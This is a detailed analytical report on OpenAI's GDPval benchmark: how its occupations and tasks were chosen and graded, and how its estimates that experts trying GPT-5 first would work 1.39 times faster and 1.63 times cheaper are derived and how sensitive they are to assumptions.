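# GDPval's estimates of time and cost savings when experts try an AI model first

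## The GDPval benchmark and the occupations it samples

GDPval is a benchmark of professional and office work that OpenAI published in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark's results to estimate that experts who try GPT-5 first, review its output, and try again or take over when the output is not good enough would finish their tasks 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper than experts working unaided. They calculated both figures without timing any experts working this way.

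GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 US occupations. Each task ends in a deliverable, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. OpenAI named the benchmark after gross domestic product (GDP) because it looked for tasks in the industries that contribute most to US output, according to its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, as a "gold subset", and the savings estimates use only these tasks. The estimates of 1.39 and 1.63 are therefore averages over the selected occupations, and how well they apply to other work depends partly on how OpenAI made the selection.

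### How OpenAI chose the occupations

GDPval first selects the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, and together about 76%. It then assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. This produces some odd placements, such as customer service representatives in finance and insurance and private detectives in retail trade.

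Within each sector, the researchers ranked occupations by total wages (roughly employment multiplied by average annual pay) and kept the top five that counted as predominantly digital. They classified occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled each task as either primarily manual and physical or primarily digital and knowledge work. The researchers then weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of their frequency, importance and relevance, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if its digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

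The later version of *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives one full calculation, for counter and rental clerks. O\*NET lists 16 tasks for this occupation. GPT-4o classed ten of them as digital, including answering telephones, computing charges and advising customers on the care of merchandise. It classed greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. The ten digital tasks carry 63.86% of the weight, and the smallest carries 5.67%, so reversing any one of those ten labels would have removed rental clerks from the benchmark. Recreation workers are even closer to the cutoff, at 62.5%.

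Most of the 44 occupations are well above the cutoff for being classed as digital. Lawyers, accountants and software developers score 100%. Registered nurses score 81%, partly because tasks can only be labelled digital or non-digital, and much talking, advising and supervising is labelled digital. Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure against an established economic framework for describing the content of jobs, and found that occupations with more digital tasks also involve more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work. This supports the classification in general but cannot settle the borderline cases.

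| Sector | Share of US GDP | Occupations, with total annual wages in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property and community association managers (24.5); counter and rental clerks (17.4); real estate sales agents (13.5); real estate brokers (4.6); concierges (1.8) |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers (33.8); administrative services managers (32.0); child, family and school social workers (24.1); supervisors of police and detectives (17.0); recreation workers (11.5) |
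| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Supervisors of production workers (51.1); buyers and purchasing agents (39.8); shipping, receiving and inventory clerks (38.5); industrial engineers (37.8); mechanical engineers (31.6) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers (239.2); lawyers (136.7); accountants and auditors (135.4); computer and information systems managers (121.4); project management specialists (108.8) |
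| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses (323.1); supervisors of office and administrative staff (107.0); medical and health services managers (77.9); nurse practitioners (40.6); medical secretaries and administrative assistants (37.9) |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers (147.7); customer service representatives (123.7); securities and financial services sales agents (52.1); personal financial advisors (43.3); financial and investment analysts (39.7) |
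| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers (477.2); supervisors of retail sales workers (58.3); pharmacists (45.1); private detectives and investigators (2.4) |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives, non-technical products (103.2); sales managers (97.2); sales representatives, technical products (33.7); supervisors of non-retail sales workers (21.4); order clerks (3.9) |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors (16.6); editors (8.2); news analysts, reporters and journalists (4.4); audio and video technicians (4.3); film and video editors (2.4) |

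GDPval covers 44 occupations, five from each sector except retail, which has four. Presumably no fifth occupation concentrated in retail passed the 60% test. Concierges are on the list because occupations are ranked only within their sector, and real estate has few other large digital occupations.

### How experts wrote and graded the tasks

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and an average of 14. Applicants went through a background check, an interview, a training course and a quiz, and roughly one in ten were accepted. Most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They did not know how OpenAI had paid its task writers, so they could not rule out that weak incentives had made the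 tasks less realistic. The conference version of the GDPval paper partly addresses this by reporting a minimum of $40 an hour, with rates that varied by occupation and experience.

Each expert based a request on work from their own career, usually with reference files, and wrote the deliverable that answers it. In one example that Brand and Burnham summarise, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price spreadsheet and World Health Organization standards that must be looked up online. In another, a service representative at a government agency answers an email about a federal retirement savings plan.

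OpenAI's models screened every submission for obvious faults, such as missing files or a task too simple to include, and the writers could ignore the advice. A human generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements, a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until it met the standard. Every task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

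In one example task from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' ICLR presentation of *GDPval*, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a procedure for handling reservations by incoming and prospective members, who can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The procedure must be a professionally branded PDF with screenshots, suitable for print and screen, which the rest of the team will use as its official reference. The request comes with two Word files, one setting out the steps of a reservation and the other containing the screenshots.

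The expert made one PDF from this material, and GPT-5 made another. A grader with experience in the occupation receives both without labels, compares them against the request and the reference files, picks the better one or declares a tie, and justifies the decision in writing. For its main results, OpenAI collected three outputs per model for each task and had three graders assess each output, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model across the gold subset. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and published figures sometimes add ties.

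The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. They concede that graders may have recognised some of the models. OpenAI's often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two people judging the same output agreed 71% of the time on average. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how OpenAI got graders to judge as a paying customer would, and not on superficial qualities. That distinction is hard to make for a branded PDF, because its appearance is part of what the client wants.

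### What the sample can represent

GDPval's gold subset has five tasks from each of 44 occupations, regardless of employment or wages. General and operations managers earn about 265 times as much in total as concierges, but both groups have the same number of tasks. An average over the gold subset therefore weights all occupations equally, and there is no reason to expect it to match an average over the hours Americans spend on knowledge work.

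Five tasks are also a small sample of any one job. The gold subset involves 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the researchers counted, or 14%, but 26 of O\*NET's 41 broader "work activities". *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article in Transformer, gives the example of recreation workers. One who directs a camp may regard managing activities and equipment rentals as the core of the job, while one at a city community centre spends far more time on scheduling and paperwork. The tasks that represent the occupation therefore depend on which workers OpenAI recruited.

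Some evidence suggests that the differences between occupations in GDPval's scores are not mostly noise. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes a separate set of synthetic benchmarks, one per occupation, whose scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's scores for the same occupations. GDPval leaves out many of the 831 occupations on OpenAI's initial list, and the correlation provides no evidence about those. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, includes a dataset of 83 further tasks that adds 36 occupations GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers.

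The more serious restriction is on which tasks qualify within each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical and manual tasks, along with tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. A registered nurse's tasks can therefore include writing a care plan but not treating a patient in person. The golf-club concierge task comes with the hard-to-find material, including written steps and screenshots, so it doesn't require learning the reservation system. It also doesn't involve telephoning a member whose booking has gone wrong.

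Brand and Burnham observe that a GDPval task supplies only the information it needs, whereas an office worker moves between many files and applications and has to keep the employer's policies in mind. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed some of the context from the requests. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, mainly for delegating isolated pieces of work, but they do not think a high score would mean that a model could take over a whole job. The savings estimates therefore seem to apply to the well-specified documents, spreadsheets and presentations within a job. GDPval does not measure what share of working time these take up.

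### Differences between sectors

The strongest models came close to parity with the experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model overall, with 47.6% of its deliverables winning or tying. According to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, it led in eight of the nine sectors, and GPT-5 came second overall with 38.8% wins or ties. Results for single occupations could differ from the overall results. In software development, Transformer reports, graders usually preferred both Claude and GPT-5 to the human.

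The savings figures don't show this variation, because Patwardhan and colleagues published only one overall average for each of four OpenAI models, with no breakdown by sector or occupation. They had no comparable time and cost data for Claude, the model with the best deliverables, so it has no savings estimate. The conference version repeats the original savings figures for the four OpenAI models, although by February 2026 the top score had reached 74%, including ties. Brand and Burnham attribute that score to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

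A purchasing agent or a film editor cannot infer their own likely time saving from the overall average of 1.39, and might even lose time. For GPT-4o, the weakest of the four models, the same calculation gives a loss of time, because experts spend so long reviewing work that they then have to redo. Experts could also lose time with GPT-5 in an occupation where it wins as rarely as GPT-4o does on average, and the overall average would not show this.

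## How the 1.4x and 1.6x figures are calculated

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the savings figures in an appendix to the GDPval paper, using simple arithmetic on four averages. These are the time an expert takes to do a task unaided (H), the time an expert takes to review a deliverable (R), the time the model takes to produce one (M), and the model's win rate (w). Each of the first three also has a corresponding cost in dollars.

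### The inputs

| Input | Time | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, doing the task unaided | 404 minutes | $361 | Experts' own reports, which reviewers checked; median wages |
| R, reviewing a deliverable | 109 minutes | $86 | Logged grading time; median wages |
| M, producing a deliverable with GPT-5 | about 4.5 minutes | about $0.76 | Records of OpenAI's programming interface |
| w, GPT-5's win rate | 39.0% | 39.0% | Graders' comparisons |

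The 404-minute figure comes from the experts who wrote the tasks, who each reported how long the task takes in real working life. Several reviewers from the same occupation checked each answer and corrected errors. To get a cost, Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the occupation's median hourly wage from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The resulting cost of $361 for 404 minutes works out to about $54 an hour.

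Review time comes from software that logged how long graders spent on their comparisons. GDPval averages only the times from each grader's first comparison for a task, presumably because graders work faster once they know the reference files. It converts the resulting average of 109 minutes to a dollar cost using the same wage data.

To measure the model's time and cost, GDPval ran each task three times through OpenAI's API, the interface other programs use to send requests to a model, and averaged the response times and invoiced charges. Its results table lists GPT-5 as 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than an expert, which works out to 4.5 minutes and 76 cents per deliverable.

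The calculation uses the win rate as the probability that an expert accepts the model's output. Patwardhan and colleagues define this rate without ties. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5's GDPval results as 38.8% wins or ties, 35.5% clear wins, and 37.1% with no ties allowed. The savings calculation uses 39.0% for GPT-5, which is closest to the rate that includes ties. The figures for o3 and GPT-4o also differ slightly between sources. They are 34.1% and 12.4% in OpenAI's chart of win rates, which TechRadar reproduces, but 35.2% and 12.5% in the savings table.

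### The naive ratio and a single try

The naive ratio is H/M. For GPT-5, it is 404/4.5, or 90, for time and 361/0.762, or 474, for cost. The ratio does not account for the quality of the output or any time the expert spends on it. The "100x faster and 100x cheaper" claim in OpenAI's announcement is this kind of comparison.

Now suppose that the expert asks the model once. The expert waits for the output and reviews it. With probability w it is good enough and the task is finished. Otherwise the expert does the whole task personally, which takes the full H. The average time is therefore

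M + R + (1 − w) × H

and the one-try ratio is H divided by that sum. With GPT-5's numbers:

| Step | Minutes | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces a deliverable (M) | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| The expert reviews it (R) | 109 | 86 |
| The expert does the task in 61% of cases (0.61 × H) | 246.4 | 220.2 |
| Average total | 359.9 | 307.0 |
| Unaided work (H) | 404 | 361 |
| One-try ratio | 1.12 | 1.18 |

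Lijo (2026) redid the time calculation from the same inputs in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, and also got 1.12.

The average of 360 minutes combines two outcomes. On a task of average length, an expert who accepts the model's output finishes in 113.5 minutes. An expert who rejects it and then does the task unaided finishes in 517.5 minutes, 28% longer than if they had worked unaided from the start. Rejection is more common, at 61%, but trying the model first still saves time on average because the 290.5 minutes saved by an acceptance far exceed the 113.5 minutes lost to a rejection.

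### Repeated tries

The published 1.39 and 1.63 belong to a different procedure, in which an expert who rejects an output asks the model for another. Patwardhan and colleagues give every attempt the same chance of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. With GPT-5 the expert always makes a first attempt, needs a second with probability 0.61, a third with probability 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37, and so on. Each attempt costs M + R. If the expert gives up after n failures and does the task personally, the average time is

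(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

The first part is the cost of all the attempts. The second is the cost of doing the task, multiplied by the probability that all n attempts fail. As n grows, that probability shrinks towards zero and only (M + R)/w remains. The repeated-try ratio is then

H/((M + R)/w)

For GPT-5's speed, M + R is 113.5 minutes. Dividing by 0.39 gives 291 minutes, and 404/291 is 1.39. For cost, M + R is $86.76, dividing by 0.39 gives $222.5, and 361/222.5 is 1.62. The published figure is 1.63, and rounding in the inputs can explain the difference. For example, a review cost of $85.60 rounds to $86, and using it reproduces 1.63 and every other cost figure in the paper's one-try and repeated-try columns.

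Dividing by w accounts for repeated attempts. At a 39% success rate, an expert needs 1/0.39, or about 2.6, attempts on average. The expert spends about 280 of the 291 minutes reviewing outputs and 11 or 12 waiting for the model. Patwardhan and colleagues call the procedure "try n times, then fix it", but 1.39 and 1.63 are the limits as n grows indefinitely, where the expert keeps resampling and never takes over the task.

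An expert with a more ordinary amount of patience would gain less:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the expert still has to do the task | Average minutes | Speed ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 360 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 37% | 333 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 23% | 317 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 8% | 301 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| No limit | 0% | 291 | 1.39 | 1.62 |

The second attempt takes 27 minutes off the average and the third takes off 16, so most of the benefit comes from the early attempts. Even with no limit on attempts, the time taken varies widely between tasks. On a task of average length, three failed attempts take 340 minutes, and a fourth attempt brings the total to 454, more than the 404 minutes of unaided work. An expert following this procedure would therefore lose time on the 23% of such tasks where the first three attempts fail.

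### The break-even win rate

An attempt costs the expert M + R and has a chance w of saving H. It is therefore worth making, on average, when w × H is larger than M + R, or when

w > (M + R)/H

For GPT-5, the right-hand side gives a break-even win rate of 113.5/404, or 28%, for time and 86.76/361, or 24%, for cost. GPT-5's actual win rate of 39.0% is above both. One attempt takes 113.5 minutes and saves an average of 0.39 × 404 = 158 minutes, for a net gain of 44 minutes, as in the one-try calculation.

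The same break-even win rate applies to repeated tries. After a failed attempt, the review time is lost either way, and the expert faces the original choice again, between spending another 113.5 minutes for a 39% chance of a finished task and starting on 404 minutes of work. Another attempt therefore saves time on average if the first one did, and if the first one lost time on average, another adds to the loss. The repeated-try ratio, w × H/(M + R), equals the win rate divided by the break-even win rate, so it is above 1 whenever the win rate is above break-even. For GPT-5's speed, the ratio is 39.0/28.1, or 1.39, and each additional percentage point of win rate adds about 0.036.

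If experts accepted every output, w would be 1 and both workflows would take M + R, so working with GPT-5 could be at most 3.56 times faster than working unaided. Lijo points out that this limit does not depend on the model's quality. A model with a 100% win rate and instant output would reach only 3.7 times, unless experts also reviewed faster.

### The results for all four models

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the formulas to GPT-5 and three earlier OpenAI models. Two of the earlier models, o4-mini and o3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

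| Model | Win rate | Speed: naive | Speed: one try | Speed: repeated tries | Cost: naive | Cost: one try | Cost: repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

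A ratio below 1 means the model-first workflow is slower or more expensive than working unaided. H and R are the same in every row, so only the win rate and the model's time and cost vary. The workflow breaks even on time at a win rate between 27% and 28% for all four models, and on cost at about 24%.

GPT-4o is far below both. An attempt takes about 110 minutes, nearly all of it review, and saves an average of 0.125 × 404, or about 50 minutes. A single try therefore raises the average time from 404 minutes by hand to 464, which gives the one-try figure of 0.87. An expert who kept resampling until an output was acceptable would go through eight outputs on average and spend 882 minutes, which gives the repeated-try figure of 0.46.

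o4-mini's win rate is only slightly above the break-even rate for speed. One try saves about six minutes on average, and unlimited resampling raises the speed ratio only to 1.06. The cost gain is larger, at 1.22, because the break-even rate for cost is lower. The win rates of o3 and GPT-5 are well above both break-even rates, and repeated tries with these models save much more than one try.

The naive ratios rank the models in exactly the opposite order. GPT-4o has the highest naive ratios for both speed and cost, but is the only one of the four that would leave the expert worse off. The model's speed makes little difference because the expert spends 109 minutes reading the output. If GPT-5 had produced its deliverables instantly, at the same quality, its repeated-try speed ratio would have risen only from 1.39 to 1.45.

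The other companies' models are missing because OpenAI ran them through their makers' own apps, which handled files better than the APIs did. According to the conference version of the paper, Claude's app does not show how long a request took or how much text the model processed. The formula can still give a rough speed estimate for Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. If Claude took as long as GPT-5 per deliverable and experts needed the same time to review its work, its repeated-try ratio would be 1.69, or 1.62 if it took ten minutes per deliverable.

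### Why the cost gain is larger than the time gain

GPT-5's win rate is the same in both calculations, so the difference between 1.39 and 1.63 must come from how much time or money an attempt takes relative to the task. Most of the difference comes from review, which takes 27% as long as doing the task (109/404) but costs only 24% as much (86/361). These figures imply an average wage of about $54 an hour for doing tasks and $47 an hour for reviewing them, although Patwardhan and colleagues used the same wage data for both. That would happen if the longest tasks were concentrated in better-paid occupations and review times varied less with pay.

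The rest of the difference between the two figures comes from how they treat the model's own time. The speed calculation counts the 4.5 minutes in which GPT-5 works as part of the expert's time. For those minutes, the cost calculation includes only a 76-cent model fee and no wage for the waiting expert. Leaving out the wage is reasonable if the expert works on something else in the meantime. If the employer pays for idle waiting, each attempt costs roughly $4 more and the cost ratio falls to about 1.55. The fee itself has almost no effect, since the rounded inputs would give 1.64 instead of 1.62 if the model were free.

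### Reading the ratios as percentages

A ratio of r corresponds to a reduction of 1 − 1/r, so 1.39 times faster means 28% less time, or 291 minutes where unaided work takes 404. Likewise, 1.63 times cheaper means 39% less cost, which equals GPT-5's win rate only by coincidence. In terms of output, experts would complete 39% more tasks in the same hours, or 63% more for the same money. The one-try ratios of 1.12 and 1.18 are reductions of 11% in time and 15% in cost.

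The percentage form is easier to compare with recorded times. *Joules-to-GDP* reports that, on the same 220 tasks, experts using AI spent about 23% less time than experts working alone, on an average weighted toward larger sectors and occupations. Those times include prompting, monitoring, review and correction, so the experts could fix a flawed draft, whereas in OpenAI's calculation they can only reject it.

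## The assumptions behind the figures and how much each one matters

The estimates of 1.39 and 1.63 depend on simplifications about how experts use a model, and on inputs that may not match the time this workflow would take. Some of these understate how useful GPT-5 would be in practice, and others overstate it. Patwardhan and colleagues list several limitations but don't calculate how much each would change the result. The recalculated ratios below come from applying the paper's formulas to changed or invented inputs, unless a source is credited.

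### Rejecting an output and starting again

The formula has the expert start again whenever an output doesn't win, but a deliverable can lose to the expert's and still be usable.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new rater disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's deliverable. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the output was usable but the human's was stronger.

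If experts rejected only the bad and catastrophic outputs, they would accept about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables instead of 39%. The one-try ratio would rise from 1.12 to 2.18 and the repeated-try ratio from 1.39 to 2.93. These figures are too high because they treat weaker work as equal to the expert's. They also correct grading errors only in GPT-5's favor. The new raters reviewed its losses and found some wins, but nobody rechecked its wins, some of which would presumably have become losses.

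How ties are counted matters less. The 39.0% win rate probably includes them, which is reasonable because the grader considered the model's output as good as the expert's. If only clear wins counted, which OpenAI lists at 35.5%, the ratios would be 1.08 for one try and 1.26 for repeated tries.

Redoing the whole task also seems excessive for many faults. In the conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons and found broken formatting in about 5% of GPT-5's outputs, missing content in another 5% and factual errors in 2%. An expert can often fix a slide layout in minutes. GPT-5 could also avoid some of these faults with better prompting. A general prompt telling it to check its files raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, and a gain of that size would lift the repeated-try ratio from 1.39 to about 1.57.

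Lijo lets the repair of a failed draft take anywhere from no time to as long as the whole task, and assumes that experts accept at least the drafts that win. Under these assumptions, one try with GPT-5 makes the work between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster. The lower bound is the paper's own one-try ratio. At the upper bound, repairs take no time, but the expert still has to review the output to find out whether it needs any. The ratio would be 1.71 if the average repair took half as long as the whole task, and 2.31 if it took a quarter as long.

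*Joules-to-GDP* recorded a 23% time saving when experts could correct the AI's drafts. This is equivalent to a ratio of 1.30, near the bottom of this range. Those experts had access to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than GPT-5. The comparison is rough because different people worked in the two conditions. The assisted experts may also have spent some of the time improving their work. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched or beat their deliverables only about half as often as it did those of the unaided experts.

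### Whether another attempt has the same chance

The repeated-try formula uses the same 39% chance of success for every attempt, but some tasks suit the model better than others, so a failure suggests that the task is a hard one. Patwardhan and colleagues write their formula with a separate win rate for each task, but they calculate the published ratios by putting averages into it.

Success rates can vary widely between tasks without changing the average. For example, if GPT-5 succeeded 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, its average would still be 39%.

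| Attempts allowed | Speed ratio if every task has a 39% chance | Speed ratio if half have 68% and half 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 0.62 |

With no limit on attempts, the expert goes through an average of ten outputs on each hard task, which takes almost 19 hours. In this case, the expert should try the model only once, then do the task themselves if the output fails. After one failure, 74% of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt has only a 25% chance of success, below the 28% needed to break even.

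*Joules-to-GDP* has evidence on this from the same 220 tasks. GLM 5.2 attempted each task four times, and an AI judge compared the outputs with the expert's work. Counting ties as wins, the first two attempts received the same verdict on 171 tasks (77.7%). GLM 5.2 won or tied on about 58% of the tasks, so if it had the same chance on every task, the verdicts would match only about 51% of the time. They would match 69% of the time in the invented case above, so GLM 5.2's results vary by task even more than in that case. The results imply that when the first attempt failed, the second succeeded only about 27% of the time. Some of the agreement could come from the judge misjudging both outputs for a task in the same way.

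The average value of the work GLM 5.2 completed successfully still rose with extra attempts, from $74.19 per task with one attempt to $85.75 with two and $93.42 with four. This counts a task as successful if any attempt won or tied. But $57.12 of the $93.42 came from tasks where all four attempts succeeded, so the extra ones were unnecessary.

Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is biased in the opposite direction. They argue in a footnote that it penalises the model too much, because an expert would adjust the prompt after each failure and review faster as the task became familiar. GLM 5.2's repeated runs don't test this, since no expert revised the request between them.

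Faster review could make a large difference. If the second review took half as long as the first, another attempt would break even at a 15% chance of success, and two tries in the invented case would give 1.21, the same as when all tasks are equally hard. The 109-minute average includes only each grader's first comparison on a task, but OpenAI's software may hold evidence on how much faster review gets after that. The 1.39 is probably too high for an expert who simply asks again, but it could be too low for one who learns from each failure.

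### Longer tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates for GPT-5 and the other models were highest on tasks that take experts less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The savings formula doesn't account for this because it multiplies the average rejection rate by the average completion time. If the model fails more often on long tasks, the formula underestimates the time experts spend redoing work.

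Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes with a 50% win rate, and the other half take 688 minutes with a 28% win rate. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but redoing the failures takes 278 minutes per task instead of 246, and the one-try ratio falls from 1.12 to 1.03. Task lengths in the gold subset vary much more than in this example, from half an hour to 100 hours with a median of five, so the bias could be larger.

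Its size depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and a much larger study found that it falls only gently. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of responses from 41 language models to text-based work tasks. On average, the workers judged 60% of responses usable without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took ten times as long. At that rate, the win rates in the example above would differ by about 5 points instead of 22, and the one-try ratio would be 1.10.

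The difference in standards doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Being usable without edits is easier than beating an expert, but Mertens and colleagues found an equally gentle slope when they counted only responses that workers rated better than an average worker's. The type of task may matter more, since their tasks are mainly text and many GDPval tasks require spreadsheets, slides or design files. In about half of the job families they studied, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by roughly 4 to 10 points, and in the rest it had no clear effect. GDPval's own decline is more direct evidence about its tasks, so the 1.12 is probably somewhat too high on this count.

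### How well the times and wages were measured

The ratios are sensitive to the times that go into them, especially when the expert makes repeated tries.

| Input changed for GPT-5 | One-try speed ratio | Repeated-try speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Completion time 20% shorter (323 minutes) | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Completion time of 9.49 hours | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 2.67 |
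| Review takes twice as long | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 30 minutes to write the first prompt | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who reported the completion times may have guessed too high or too low. If the true average were below 291 minutes, which is 28% less than the reported average, the gain from trying the model repeatedly would disappear.

The paper also gives two different average times for the same 220 tasks. The savings analysis uses 404 minutes, which fits the seven hours in the introduction, but a table of task statistics gives a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. The average dollar values are much closer, at $361 and $398. Patwardhan and colleagues kept both sets of figures in the conference version without explaining the difference. If the longer time is correct and the other inputs stay the same, the published speed gain is far too low.

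The review time of 109 minutes has the largest effect in the table, but it comes from grading. A grader reads two deliverables and writes a justification, while an expert using the workflow reads one and decides whether to use it. Both have to study the request and the reference files, but the expert needs to do that anyway to complete the task, so the formula counts that time twice when the expert rejects an output. For these reasons, 109 minutes is probably too long. However, a grader can spot an error when the two deliverables disagree, while an expert with only the model's output has to check it against the source files, which could take longer.

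Patwardhan and colleagues note that the median wages in their cost estimates probably understate what such experienced people earn. This hardly affects the ratio, because higher wages raise the cost of reviewing and the cost of doing the task by about the same proportion. Doubling all wages would leave the cost ratio for repeated tries at about 1.63. But if the reviewer earned 50% more than the person who would otherwise do the task, the ratio would fall to about 1.09.

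### Writing the prompt

The formula allows no time for writing the request. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders rated 89% of the gold subset's requests as well specified, but an expert at work often has to gather the necessary information and write it down. Lijo's model has separate terms for the time spent specifying a task, waiting and checking, all of which limit the possible speedup. For GPT-5, 44 minutes of preparation would cancel the gain from one try. The loss would be smaller if the expert had to gather the same information when working unaided.

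A shorter prompt takes less time to write but can make the model perform worse. Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on shortened requests that were 42% as long as the originals on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human graders found that GPT-5 performed worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier version of the gold subset, so the win rates from this experiment can't replace the 39.0% in the savings formula. But an expert can still work out how much a more detailed prompt would need to help. With one try, spending 30 extra minutes on the prompt saves time overall only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 7 percentage points.

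### Checking human work

The comparison favors unaided experts in some ways too. Patwardhan and colleagues count the time to review a model's output but not the time to review a human's, although professionals commonly check their own work or have a supervisor check it. Their formula also assumes that the expert's own work is always good enough.

The effect of leaving out review of human work depends on who does the review. If human work also needs 109 minutes of checking, but the expert's review of the model's output makes a further check unnecessary, the ratios rise to 1.20 for one try and 1.76 for repeated tries. If a supervisor instead spends 109 minutes on every finished deliverable, including those the expert has accepted from the model, the ratios fall to 1.09 and 1.28 because both workflows lengthen by the same amount.

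### Errors that reach the client

An expert using the workflow can also accept an output that contains a serious mistake. Lijo points out that GDPval's calculation assumes perfect review, while any real review misses some errors. The calculation therefore provides no evidence on how many errors experts using the workflow would miss, or whether experts working unaided would make fewer.

Trusting the model too much lets more errors through and also makes the workflow look faster. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer check financial figures in briefs drafted by another AI, where 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment shows why a shorter review isn't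 necessarily a real saving, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

The savings formula also leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this for catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Their examples include giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and insulting a customer. If 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs are catastrophic, that is about 1.8% of all its outputs. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these and unaided experts make no such mistakes, about one task in 550 would end in a catastrophic error. The time saved by trying GPT-5 once per task would then be lost if each error took more than about 400 hours of work to put right. A wrong diagnosis could take that long, though an insulted customer rarely would.

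## From savings per task to claims about the economy

OpenAI left the estimates of 1.39 and 1.63 out of its public announcement of GDPval. Instead, it claimed that the most advanced models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". This is a naive ratio, and OpenAI immediately noted that it counts only the model's running time and API charges, leaving out the human oversight, iteration and integration that real workplaces need. OpenAI gave no number for the model-first workflow, saying only that it expected trying a model before a human to save time and money.

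Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* reported the hundredfold claim and, in the next item, OpenAI's caveat about the human work it leaves out. It didn't include the model-first estimates, so readers couldn't tell how much that work would matter. For GPT-5, adding one review per task lowers the speed ratio from 90 to 3.56 even if experts accept every output, and accounting for the model's failures lowers it to 1.39. Lijo makes the same comparison and argues that any claim about saved time should cover the whole workflow until someone uses the deliverable.

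OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that the value of AI comes from complementing workers, and that its direct effect on the job market would be hard to track.

### Mollick's two essays

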